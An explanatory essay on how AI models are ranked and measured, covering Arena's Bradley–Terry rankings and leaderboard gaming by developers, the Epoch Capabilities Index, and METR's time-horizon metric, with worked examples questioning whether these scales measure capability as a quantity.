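Each of the three models beats each of the others on at least one task, so no ranking of them holds on all the tasks. Michell's rule is for ranking people, and he did not extend it to AI models. If we do, none of the three ranks above another, and the result is again only a partial order.

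More votes would not change this, because the voters in this example already agree about every task. How much each task should count is still undecided.

A single score also doesn't show which models have been compared directly. In September 2024, Arena's votes covered 129 models but only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*), so more than half of the pairs had no direct votes.

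For Italian creative writing, Moondra and colleagues found votes in which a Llama 4 model beat a GPT-4.1 model and OpenAI's o3 beat a Nova model. Nobody had compared a model from the first pair with one from the second, but Bradley–Terry still ranked all four. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) offers a more cautious method. It sorts competitors into ranked blocks and adds a diagram of the individual comparisons that the evidence supports, including any cycles.

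### How averaging forces an order

Averaging turns the three-way example into a complete ranking by giving each task a weight. Suppose the better model on each task wins 70 per cent of the votes. If half the prompts concern coding, a quarter translation and a quarter letter writing, the average win rates are 55 per cent for A, 50 for B and 45 for C. The order becomes B, C, A if translation makes up half the prompts instead, and C, A, B if letter writing does, although the quality of the models' answers has not changed.

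With equal numbers of each kind of prompt, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 57 per cent of the time. Bradley–Terry then gives all three the same score and predicts a 50 per cent win rate for each pair. Composite benchmark scores also need weights, but these come from the choice of tests rather than the mix of visitors' prompts.

Averages can also reverse two models when a third enters. Suppose A beats B on three tasks out of five, so that A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6. A new model, D, then comes last on the first three tasks and between B and A on the other two:

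| | Tasks 1 to 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| D | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

B is now ahead, although neither A nor B has changed on any task. D is worse than B at everything, so B's developer could cause this reversal by entering a weaker version of B. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) calls this kind of tactic strategic nomination. The tactic could lift a model by up to 15 places under the Borda count, a voting method equivalent to averaging ranks, and by up to 8 under a version that gives more weight to the top places.

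Average win rates have the same weakness. Suppose A beats B 55 per cent of the time, but a new model loses to A 60 per cent of the time and to B 90 per cent. A's average is then 57.5 per cent and B's is 67.5, so adding the new model moves B ahead of A. Bradley–Terry would also put B first if every pair had the same number of votes.

If the product rule held exactly, however, adding a new model could not change the order of the other two, except through chance errors, because its results against them would imply the same gap as the direct votes between them. The slope of 0.99 for unrelated models is therefore reassuring. Near-copies are a greater concern, but when Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for them, no model moved more than three places.

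When a test compares every model with the same opponent, the rankings depend heavily on the opponent chosen. Xu and colleagues found that the ranking by win rate changed when the opponent was Llama 3 70B instead of Claude 3 Opus. Having every model face every other reduced this dependence and produced rankings that agreed more closely with Chatbot Arena's.

### Selective submission

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that Bradley–Terry assumes the votes are an unbiased sample. It documents private testing on Arena, where a company can try several unreleased versions of a model and publish the one that does best.

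Choosing the best result inflates a score even if the versions are identical. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 8 points too high on average. In the November table, 8 extra points would have lifted the tenth-placed model to fifth. Votes cast after release should gradually correct this error if Arena does not count votes from the private tests. If the versions really differ, the company will tend to pick the one that appeals most to Arena's visitors, and further votes will not remove that advantage.

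### When a forced ranking is useful

A ranking can be useful even if it does not hold on every task. Someone who wants a single model for a wide range of questions has to decide how much each task counts, and Arena's mix of tasks is reasonable for a person whose prompts and tastes resemble those of its visitors. For that person, the model with the highest average win rate is most likely to give a better answer than a randomly chosen rival. The ranking doesn't need to measure capability for this purpose, because the person wants answers that people with similar tastes prefer.

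The overall ranking is a weaker guide for people who differ from the average visitor. In a simulation based on Arena data, *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) found that the top places in a Bradley–Terry ranking did not always represent sizeable groups of voters fairly. Someone who builds websites would do better to consult the front-end table, and a hospital that wants to summarize patients' records may find no table that matches its work.

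Such users can collect their own votes. Bakshi and colleagues calculated that about 260 direct votes are enough to estimate one model's win rate against another to within about 3 percentage points. They recommend direct votes particularly for a company comparing a new version of a model with the old one, because Arena's scores make the odds between closely related models look more even than they are.

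## The Epoch Capabilities Index

Arena ranks AI models by votes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, ranks them by benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100 per cent. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's benchmark scores into a single number. Epoch AI calls the scale linear and writes that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, people can use the index to say how fast AI is improving as well as which model is ahead.

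### A curve for each benchmark

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model m a capability C_m, and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

This is the Rasch model's curve with a slope added and a whole benchmark in place of a single question. A model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73 per cent if the slope is 1, as in the Rasch model, and 95 per cent if the slope is 3. A steeper slope therefore means that the benchmark separates models more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability.

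A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores alone do not determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every slope. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a language benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5.

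The published index instead uses two models as its fixed points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those 20 points cover 0.84 of the original units, so one unit equals about 24 points. Like changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit, changing the fixed points keeps equal gains in score equal, but it gives no reason to think that they reflect equal gains in capability.

Epoch refits its whole statistical model as new results arrive, so an AI model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. OpenAI's o1 has 142.28 points in the table accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and 142.67 in Epoch AI's later table of leading models. The scores of three other AI models that appear in both tables changed by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

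### Linking weak and strong models

No benchmark suits every model, because weak models score close to 0 on the hard ones and strong models score close to 100 per cent on the easy ones. Ho and colleagues therefore compare weak and strong models through the models in between. Suppose models A and B have both taken an easy test, and B and C a hard one. The easy test gives the distance in capability from A to B, the hard test gives the distance from B to C, and the sum is the distance from A to C. This method assumes that such distances exist and can be added.

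The links are also thin. Ho and colleagues had only about a fifth of the possible scores, even after leaving out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab refitted the index on a larger table in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), but only 6 per cent of that table was filled.

In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) compares the index's method with "vertical scaling", in which educational testers join the tests for different school years into one long scale. Depending on how the testers join them, children's learning seems either to speed up or to slow down as they grow older, and testers have little evidence to decide which is right. Lewis adds that human tests often have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers, far more data than the index has.

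The result also depends on how benchmark makers divide up their questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count for about twice as much, although the questions would be the same. The scale of functional independence has the same weakness, since it counts dressing as two tasks.

### Two gains of 17 points

GPT-4, from March 2023, has 125.8 points, and o1, from December 2024, has 142.7 in the later edition, a difference of about 17 points. GPT-5 has 150 by definition, and GPT-6 Astra has 167 on Epoch AI's September 2026 page about it, also a difference of about 17 points.

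The first gain is very uncertain even on Epoch's own assumptions. GPT-4's confidence interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7, and o1's from 139.9 to 143.8. At the extremes of these intervals, the gain could be as small as 7 points or as large as 29.

Even if all four scores were exact, the gain from GPT-4 to o1 would come mostly from different tests than the gain from GPT-5 to Astra. GPT-4 and o1 differ widely on benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MATH Level 5 (competition problems). These benchmarks are not much use for comparing GPT-5 with Astra, because leading models now get nearly everything right. The best GPQA Diamond score in the Policy Lab's data is 94.6 per cent. GPT-5 and Astra differ on harder tests such as FrontierMath Tier 4, which covers research-level mathematics. When that test launched in July 2025, a month before GPT-5 came out, the best model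 scored about 5 per cent. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

The curve is what connects the two stretches. As in the Rasch model, equal gains in capability multiply the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor. Suppose that on two imaginary benchmarks, 17 points multiply the odds by 9:

| | GPT-4 | o1 | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
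|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier benchmark | 25% | 75% | 89% | 99% |
| Harder benchmark | 1% | 11% | 25% | 75% |

On the easier benchmark, the model behind the index treats the rise from 89 to 99 per cent as equal to the rise from 25 to 75. Small flaws could spoil this comparison. If the answer key were wrong for 5 per cent of the questions, for example, Astra could not reach 99 per cent however capable it was. On the harder benchmark, the first gain runs from 1 to 11 per cent, which a few lucky guesses could produce. The claim that the two gains are equal therefore depends on scores near 0 and 100 per cent, where they are least informative.

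Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent. It accounted for 86.8 per cent of the variation in scores, against 86.4 per cent for the original curve, and the two predicted held-out scores about equally well. On the easier benchmark alone, the straight line would make the first gain five times as large as the second. A full refit would also use harder benchmarks, so it might not produce such a contrast. Lewis expects the choice of curve to change small gaps between models but leave the overall picture much the same, partly because the scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' rank order.

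A perfect fit would not settle the matter either, because Michell's way of rewriting the Rasch model works here too. Let c be a number that doubles with every 17 points, starting from 1 for GPT-4, and let d be the same relabelling of a benchmark's difficulty. The equation becomes

score = c^k / (c^k + d^k),

where k depends on the benchmark's slope. It predicts exactly the same scores as before. But the four models now stand at 1, 2, 2.7 and 5.4, and the second gain is about 2.7 times as large as the first.

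People's impressions do not fit the original scale very well, so Epoch's word "impressive" is at best a weak reason to prefer it. In a version of the fit that includes older models, Ho and colleagues found a gain of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, although many people had found the earlier jump more impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later gain less noticeable, and they warn that the early scores are unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but anyone who uses them to discount people's impressions needs another account of what a point means.

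### Refitting the index and predicting scores

Epoch can defend the index by pointing to its results. Ho and colleagues refitted it 100 times on random selections of benchmarks. The median estimate of the leading models' improvement was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95 per cent of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

They also checked whether companies had inflated their models' scores by training for particular tests. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results leading companies had published than on others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

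The fitted numbers also reproduce most benchmark scores quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, they account for 81 per cent of the variation on average. A model that does well on one test generally does well on others, so a single number is a useful summary of its performance.

But the exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on the image-based benchmark GeoBench, while Gemini models do the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham, who found that two numbers per model explain most of the variation. One is general capability. The other, which he calls "Claudiness", is strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics.

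The Policy Lab tried giving each model four numbers, which roughly represent abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four numbers predicted left-out scores much better than a single number did, by about thirty times the margin of error, but they were less stable. The lab had to add assumptions, such as that new releases in a model family usually improve, and four of its ten runs still placed the human groups and 18 AI models differently from the other six.

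Comparing AI models with people shows most clearly why one number is not enough. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA, and many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single capability number can rank people and these models correctly on both tests.

Researchers also disagree about how many numbers it takes to describe the abilities of AI models when people are left out of the comparison. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three underlying factors, and attributes the disagreement partly to changes in which AI models researchers test.

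None of these checks tests the distances directly, but the equation suggests one that would. Let L(m) be the logarithm of model m's odds of success on a benchmark. The difference between two models' values of L is the benchmark's slope times the difference in their capabilities. If we divide one such difference by another, the slope disappears:

[L(o1) − L(GPT-4)] / [L(Astra) − L(GPT-5)] = (C_o1 − C_GPT-4) / (C_Astra − C_GPT-5).

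On the index, the right-hand side is about 1, so the left-hand side should be about 1 on every benchmark that all four models have taken. Richter's theory similarly predicted that the ratio of two earthquakes' traces would be the same at every distance. The prediction would be hard to check with these four models, because few benchmarks are both easy enough for GPT-4 and hard enough for Astra. It would be easier to check with models closer together in capability.

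Double cancellation would not be a fair test of the index in its present form, because it requires benchmarks to have the same order of difficulty for every model, and the index allows that order to differ. For example, two benchmarks could both have a difficulty of 0, but one could have a slope of 1 and the other a slope of 3. A model with a capability of −1 should then score 27 per cent on the first and 5 per cent on the second, while a model with a capability of 1 should score 73 and 95 per cent. The second benchmark is therefore harder than the first for the weaker model but easier for the stronger one.

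Lewis suggests that researchers could get round this by assembling benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, fitting a Rasch model to them and then testing whether the results are additive. He thinks that success would still establish only a unit of skill at answering benchmark questions, which need not be a unit of the broader skill, such as mathematics, that the questions are meant to test.

Another kind of evidence would be a law that connects capability with some other quantity, as the law of mixtures does for temperature. Ho and colleagues find that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. But the slope varies. When converted to points on the index, the gain from ten times as much compute was about 10 points in the first generation of Meta's Llama models, 11 in the second and 7 in Llama 3.1, with only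 four models in each generation. Even a more regular law would not give a reason to prefer one of the two sets of labels, because on the doubling scale capability would rise as a power of compute, which is just as simple.

### The acceleration of April 2024

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, or about 90 per cent faster. It advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

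An acceleration is a comparison between steps at different heights of the scale, so it can disappear under an order-preserving relabelling. The first column of scores below is a simplified series with Epoch's two rates. The other two columns keep the scores up to 126 and compress those above it:

| April | Best score | First relabelling | Second relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
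| 2023 | 118 | 118 | 118 |
| 2024 | 126 | 126 | 126 |
| 2025 | 141 | 134 | 130 |
| 2026 | 156 | 142 | 134 |
| Gain per year | 8, then 15 | 8, then 8 | 8, then 4 |

All three columns put the models in the same order. The speed of progress nearly doubles in the first column, stays constant in the second, and halves in the third.

Even if we accept Epoch's labels, the change of speed could be noise. Ho and colleagues had found a similar change, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They then tested their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it detected an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

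Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* used a better test, comparing how well several trends predicted data that had been held back. Three of four measures, including the index, showed strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. Two separate lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

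Lewis offers another explanation. Reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where they do best. If these benchmarks dominate the upper part of the scale, an improvement in reasoning will look like faster general progress. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes averaging about 1.5 times those of earlier ones, as Lewis would expect if the new tests were especially good at separating reasoning models.

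WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration, also fits this explanation. It is a single benchmark with a fairly shallow slope, so the mix of tests could not change. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and WeirdML is only one benchmark. But Epoch's result does not rule the explanation out, because a trend can predict new scores well even if the mix of tests produced it. An index based on the same wide range of benchmarks before and after 2024 would be a better test. The Policy Lab found that the older question-answering benchmarks could not contribute to such an index yet, because nobody had run them on the latest models.

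Companies now use similar indexes to monitor their own progress. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has adapted the method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's because the two datasets overlap little. Globaia reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's version in an assessment of 5 November 2026, which estimated that the pace of progress at the company had about doubled. Outsiders cannot check how the choice of benchmarks affects such a result without seeing them, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

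### Theories of capability

In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that every evaluation assumes a theory of what it means to be capable, and that evaluators should say which one. They describe several theories that psychologists developed for people, and these lead to different views of the two 17-point gains.

The simplest theory treats capability as the average share of questions a model gets right. Each question counts equally, and gains are expressed in percentage points. In a theory like the one behind the index, capability is a latent attribute that affects the odds of success. Two models with the same number of right answers can then differ in capability, because they may have answered different questions correctly.

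A third theory treats capability as a set of skills that a model has or lacks. For example, working out 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction, so a model with only one of these skills should fail unless it guesses correctly. On this theory, o1 has certain skills that GPT-4 lacks, and Astra has other skills that GPT-5 lacks. Michell's argument about mathematics tests would then apply to AI models too, and the two gains would not be equal, nor would either be larger than the other.

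The data do not yet show which theory is right. In the Policy Lab's main version, strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the computation did not reach a stable solution.

Jo and Wilson also doubt that theories designed for people can be applied to AI models unchanged. These theories treat mistakes as random, whereas an AI model may consistently fail a question because of its wording or layout. Most benchmarks word each question only one way, and testing more models on the same wording cannot reveal the problem. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers would record and justify their assumptions.

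Ho and colleagues already state their main assumption, that one number can represent a model's capabilities. They add that this is "of course not the case" and that they adopted it for simplicity. A card for the index would still need a reason to regard equal changes in the odds as equal gains in capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that people who want to show how much better models have become should simply put examples of the models' work side by side.

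## METR's time horizon

The Epoch index scores AI models in points, which have no meaning outside the index. METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, scores them in minutes and hours. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Minutes are units of a real quantity, so eight minutes is twice as long as four, but a model with an eight-minute horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as a model with a four-minute one.

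### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person succeeded in 30 minutes and another in 120, the task counts as √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes long. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.

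For each model, a computer finds the curve that best fits the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The same equation is simpler in terms of odds:

odds of success = (h / t)^β.

Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall by a factor of 16, from 4 to 1/4, as task length rises by the same factor, from 15 to 240 minutes. So β is 1, and the odds are h/t. Since the odds are 4 at 15 minutes, h is 60 minutes. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this model is 15 minutes. Real results do not fit the curve exactly, so a computer finds the values of β and h that best fit all the tasks.

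METR bases the difficulty of each task on how long people take to complete it, not on the models' successes and failures, which it wants to explain. The Lexile programme shares this advantage. It also means that testing a new model cannot change the other models' horizons, although it can change their scores on the Epoch index.

### From 3.5 minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The first three rows come from that update:

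| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. Mythos Preview has only a lower bound because, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks cannot support reliable estimates above 16 hours.

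In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a software mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, so Opus 4.5's would fall from 320 minutes to no less than 256. Some reasonable choices in the analysis have larger effects. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems.

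The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. People had been timed completing only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR's staff estimated the lengths of the rest. METR thinks 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so an "eight-hour" task might take from 2 to 32 hours.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

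### Clock time, difficulty and capability

A horizon of 214 minutes is a length of time, which is a different attribute from the difficulty of a task or the capability of a model. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer is a different attribute from temperature.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that METR's method assumes a task that takes people an hour is harder than one that takes a minute. This is plausible as a ranking, but difficulty does not add up as time does, or as length does when rods are laid end to end. Someone who solves 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems in a row has worked for 1,000 hours, but METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share the work.

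The length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. One problem, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. AI models failed at it in about 30 attempts, which would be surprising for a five-minute task but not for a 93-minute one. Contractors' times therefore seem to predict models' success better than maintainers' times do. The ratio between the two times differs from task to task, so one can't be converted to the other by a fixed factor, as inches can to centimetres.

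A change can even make a task longer for people and easier for a model. Kwa and colleagues changed a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents by giving the files meaningless names and removing the report's name from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34 to 50 per cent. In the original version, o1 had often searched for the report by the name in the question, which did not quite match its real name, and then guessed.

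The same problem shows up across the whole set of tasks. AI models tend to do unexpectedly badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38. If people's times captured everything that makes a task hard for AI models, one model's unexpected failures would not help predict another's. Some tasks are therefore harder for AI models in general than their length suggests. METR calls human time a "very imperfect proxy" for this kind of difficulty.

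Even with a perfect measure of difficulty, we would not know how to measure capability. An increase in horizon from 4 hours to 8 hours is 60 times as large in minutes as one from 4 minutes to 8 minutes, but the two increases are equal on the logarithmic scale of METR's chart. The equation predicts the same successes whether we label a model with h or with log h, and measuring h in minutes does not establish which label is proportional to capability.

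Kwa and colleagues do not treat the horizon as an amount of capability either. They point out that a system that matched human experts on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon but would not be capable of everything. They also applied their method to the people who did the tasks and got a horizon of about an hour and a half, although METR had paid those people to spend up to eight hours on each task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is too low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early.

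METR has also tried a measure based on money, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a person and an AI model achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a project to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR assumed that people earn $150 an hour. If wages halved, any horizon above zero would fall, even though the AI models would be no less capable.

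### From 4 to 8 minutes and from 4 to 8 hours

Four of Kwa and colleagues' examples show what lies on either side of these steps:

| Length | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor |

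The step from 4 to 8 minutes lies between the first two tasks, and the step from 4 to 8 hours lies between the last two. In each pair, the longer task takes about nine times as long.

To fix the simulation, a model has to read files in an unfamiliar format and recognise what is wrong with them, which looking up a fact does not require. To speed up the trading program, it has to know how to program a graphics processor, find the slow calculations and change them without breaking the rest of the program. These two sets of extra skills have no obvious common unit, so the steps between tasks may differ in kind, as Michell argued about mathematics tests.

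The models' mistakes give this view some support. GPT-3 often could not write a command in the required format, so it failed at all the longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them it kept repeating an action that did not work. o1 did this in only 2 of the 32 failures they read, but gave up too soon in 16. So part of one advance was learning to issue commands, and part of the next was learning to recover from mistakes.

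On a rival view, long tasks require more of the same thing, namely reliability. Suppose a model has a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each minute of human work. Doubling its horizon would then mean halving that risk, whether from 4 to 8 minutes or from 4 to 8 hours, and the horizon would measure a real quantity. The chance of success would be

P(success) = 2^(−t/h),

which makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a larger gap, with 80% horizons between a quarter and a sixth as long.

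A constant risk also cannot explain how GPT-5 performs on tasks close to its horizon. Of the tasks that are between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. If the risk depended only on length, six attempts at a task would all have the same result less than 10 per cent of the time, but they do so about two-thirds of the time.

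We would expect this pattern if each task required particular skills that GPT-5 either has or lacks. The tasks are varied, and the public ones in *Think Fast* (2026) include building a basic web server, breaking into a practice database and altering images slightly to fool a program that classifies them. But the pattern would also arise if tasks of the same length differed widely in the amount of a single kind of difficulty. To rule that out, researchers would need to know which skills each task requires and which of them each model has.

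### Growth at a steady rate

The best argument for treating the horizon as a measure of capability is that it has grown so regularly. It rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, a factor of about 3,300. An exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals, accounts for at least 96 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Models released later in 2025 roughly continued the trend. It would be odd for an arbitrary set of labels to follow such a simple law.

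The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. The number of components is a quantity because we can count them, and it would still be one if it had grown irregularly. Its steady growth does not show that the usefulness of computers is a quantity that doubles at the same rate.

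Growth could also be steady even if capability is not a quantity. Kwa and colleagues note that the computation used to train leading models has doubled every 6 to 10 months. If companies keep multiplying their resources, models could acquire new kinds of skill at a regular pace, each allowing them to do longer tasks.

Still, someone who treats quantity as a working hypothesis can reasonably ask whether the regularity survives changes in the period, the success rate and the tasks. The doubling time does depend on the period and the tasks:

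| Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Enlarged | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | Enlarged | 89 days | 17 times |

The confidence interval for the first figure is 166 to 240 days. More recent reports give lower figures. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's earlier chart, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update.

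A change in the growth rate weakens an argument that relied on a constant rate, but it is not evidence that the attribute isn't a quantity. A car's distance from home is a quantity even when the car accelerates. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the faster growth will end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computation.

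When METR enlarged its set of tasks, its estimate of the time horizon fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5. The new estimate for GPT-5 is within its old margin of error, but the one for GPT-4 is just below its old margin. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in return for better tasks.

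### Success at 50 and 80 per cent

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls the 50 per cent standard arbitrary and notes that horizons are much shorter at 80 per cent. The choice would not matter if the two horizons always differed by the same factor, as lengths in inches and centimetres do. In Kwa and colleagues' results, horizons doubled every 207 days at 50 per cent and every 204 days at 80 per cent, so the choice made little difference to the trend.

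For Opus 4.6, however, the factor is about ten, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes. Such differences can change the ranking. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, while model B has a 50% horizon of 50 minutes and a slope of 2. Their 80% horizons are 15 and 25 minutes, so A ranks higher at 50% and B ranks higher at 80%.

Part of the gap for Opus 4.6 comes from how the curve is fitted. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the only way to fit those failures is to make the whole curve shallower. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed performance was better.

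METR also tried giving every model the same slope, and this predicted results on unseen tasks better than any of the alternatives. This is some evidence that a single scale fits the results. With a common slope, the 50% and 80% horizons differ by the same factor for every model, and the models keep the same order at every success rate. The equation then becomes a Rasch model with difficulties taken from how long people took, so researchers could run the test that suits Lexile by checking whether the ratio of two models' odds of success is the same on short tasks as on long ones.

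### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in other fields, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. It also found exponential growth there, but with very different horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

Different horizons would not matter if the ratio between two models stayed the same from one kind of work to another. Kwa and colleagues' results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, allow a check:

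| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.83 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Ratio | 6 | 62 |

The ratios differ by a factor of ten, but inaccurate timings may be the cause. SWE-bench Verified relies on estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who already knew the software. When METR timed contractors on four of the problems estimated at under 15 minutes, the contractors took about 33 minutes on average, against the 4 minutes that Kwa and colleagues had assumed. On two longer problems, the estimates were about right. Correcting the times for the short problems would raise the weaker model's horizon most and bring the ratios closer together, but four problems are too few to show how close.

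The gap is also large for everyday work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal data from Google and OpenAI, and finds that AI models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for unclear requests and faulty tools. Projections that combine METR's results with the Epoch index give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Employees might work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors because they know their own projects, but the projected horizons would still be three or four times as long as those Naam finds.

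The remainder may reflect how tidy METR's tasks are. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises the tasks as unrealistic and the sample of people who did them as small and biased. Kwa and colleagues had scored their tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as unclear goals or a changing environment. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points below what the task's length predicted. The average task scored 3.2, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. But success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones.

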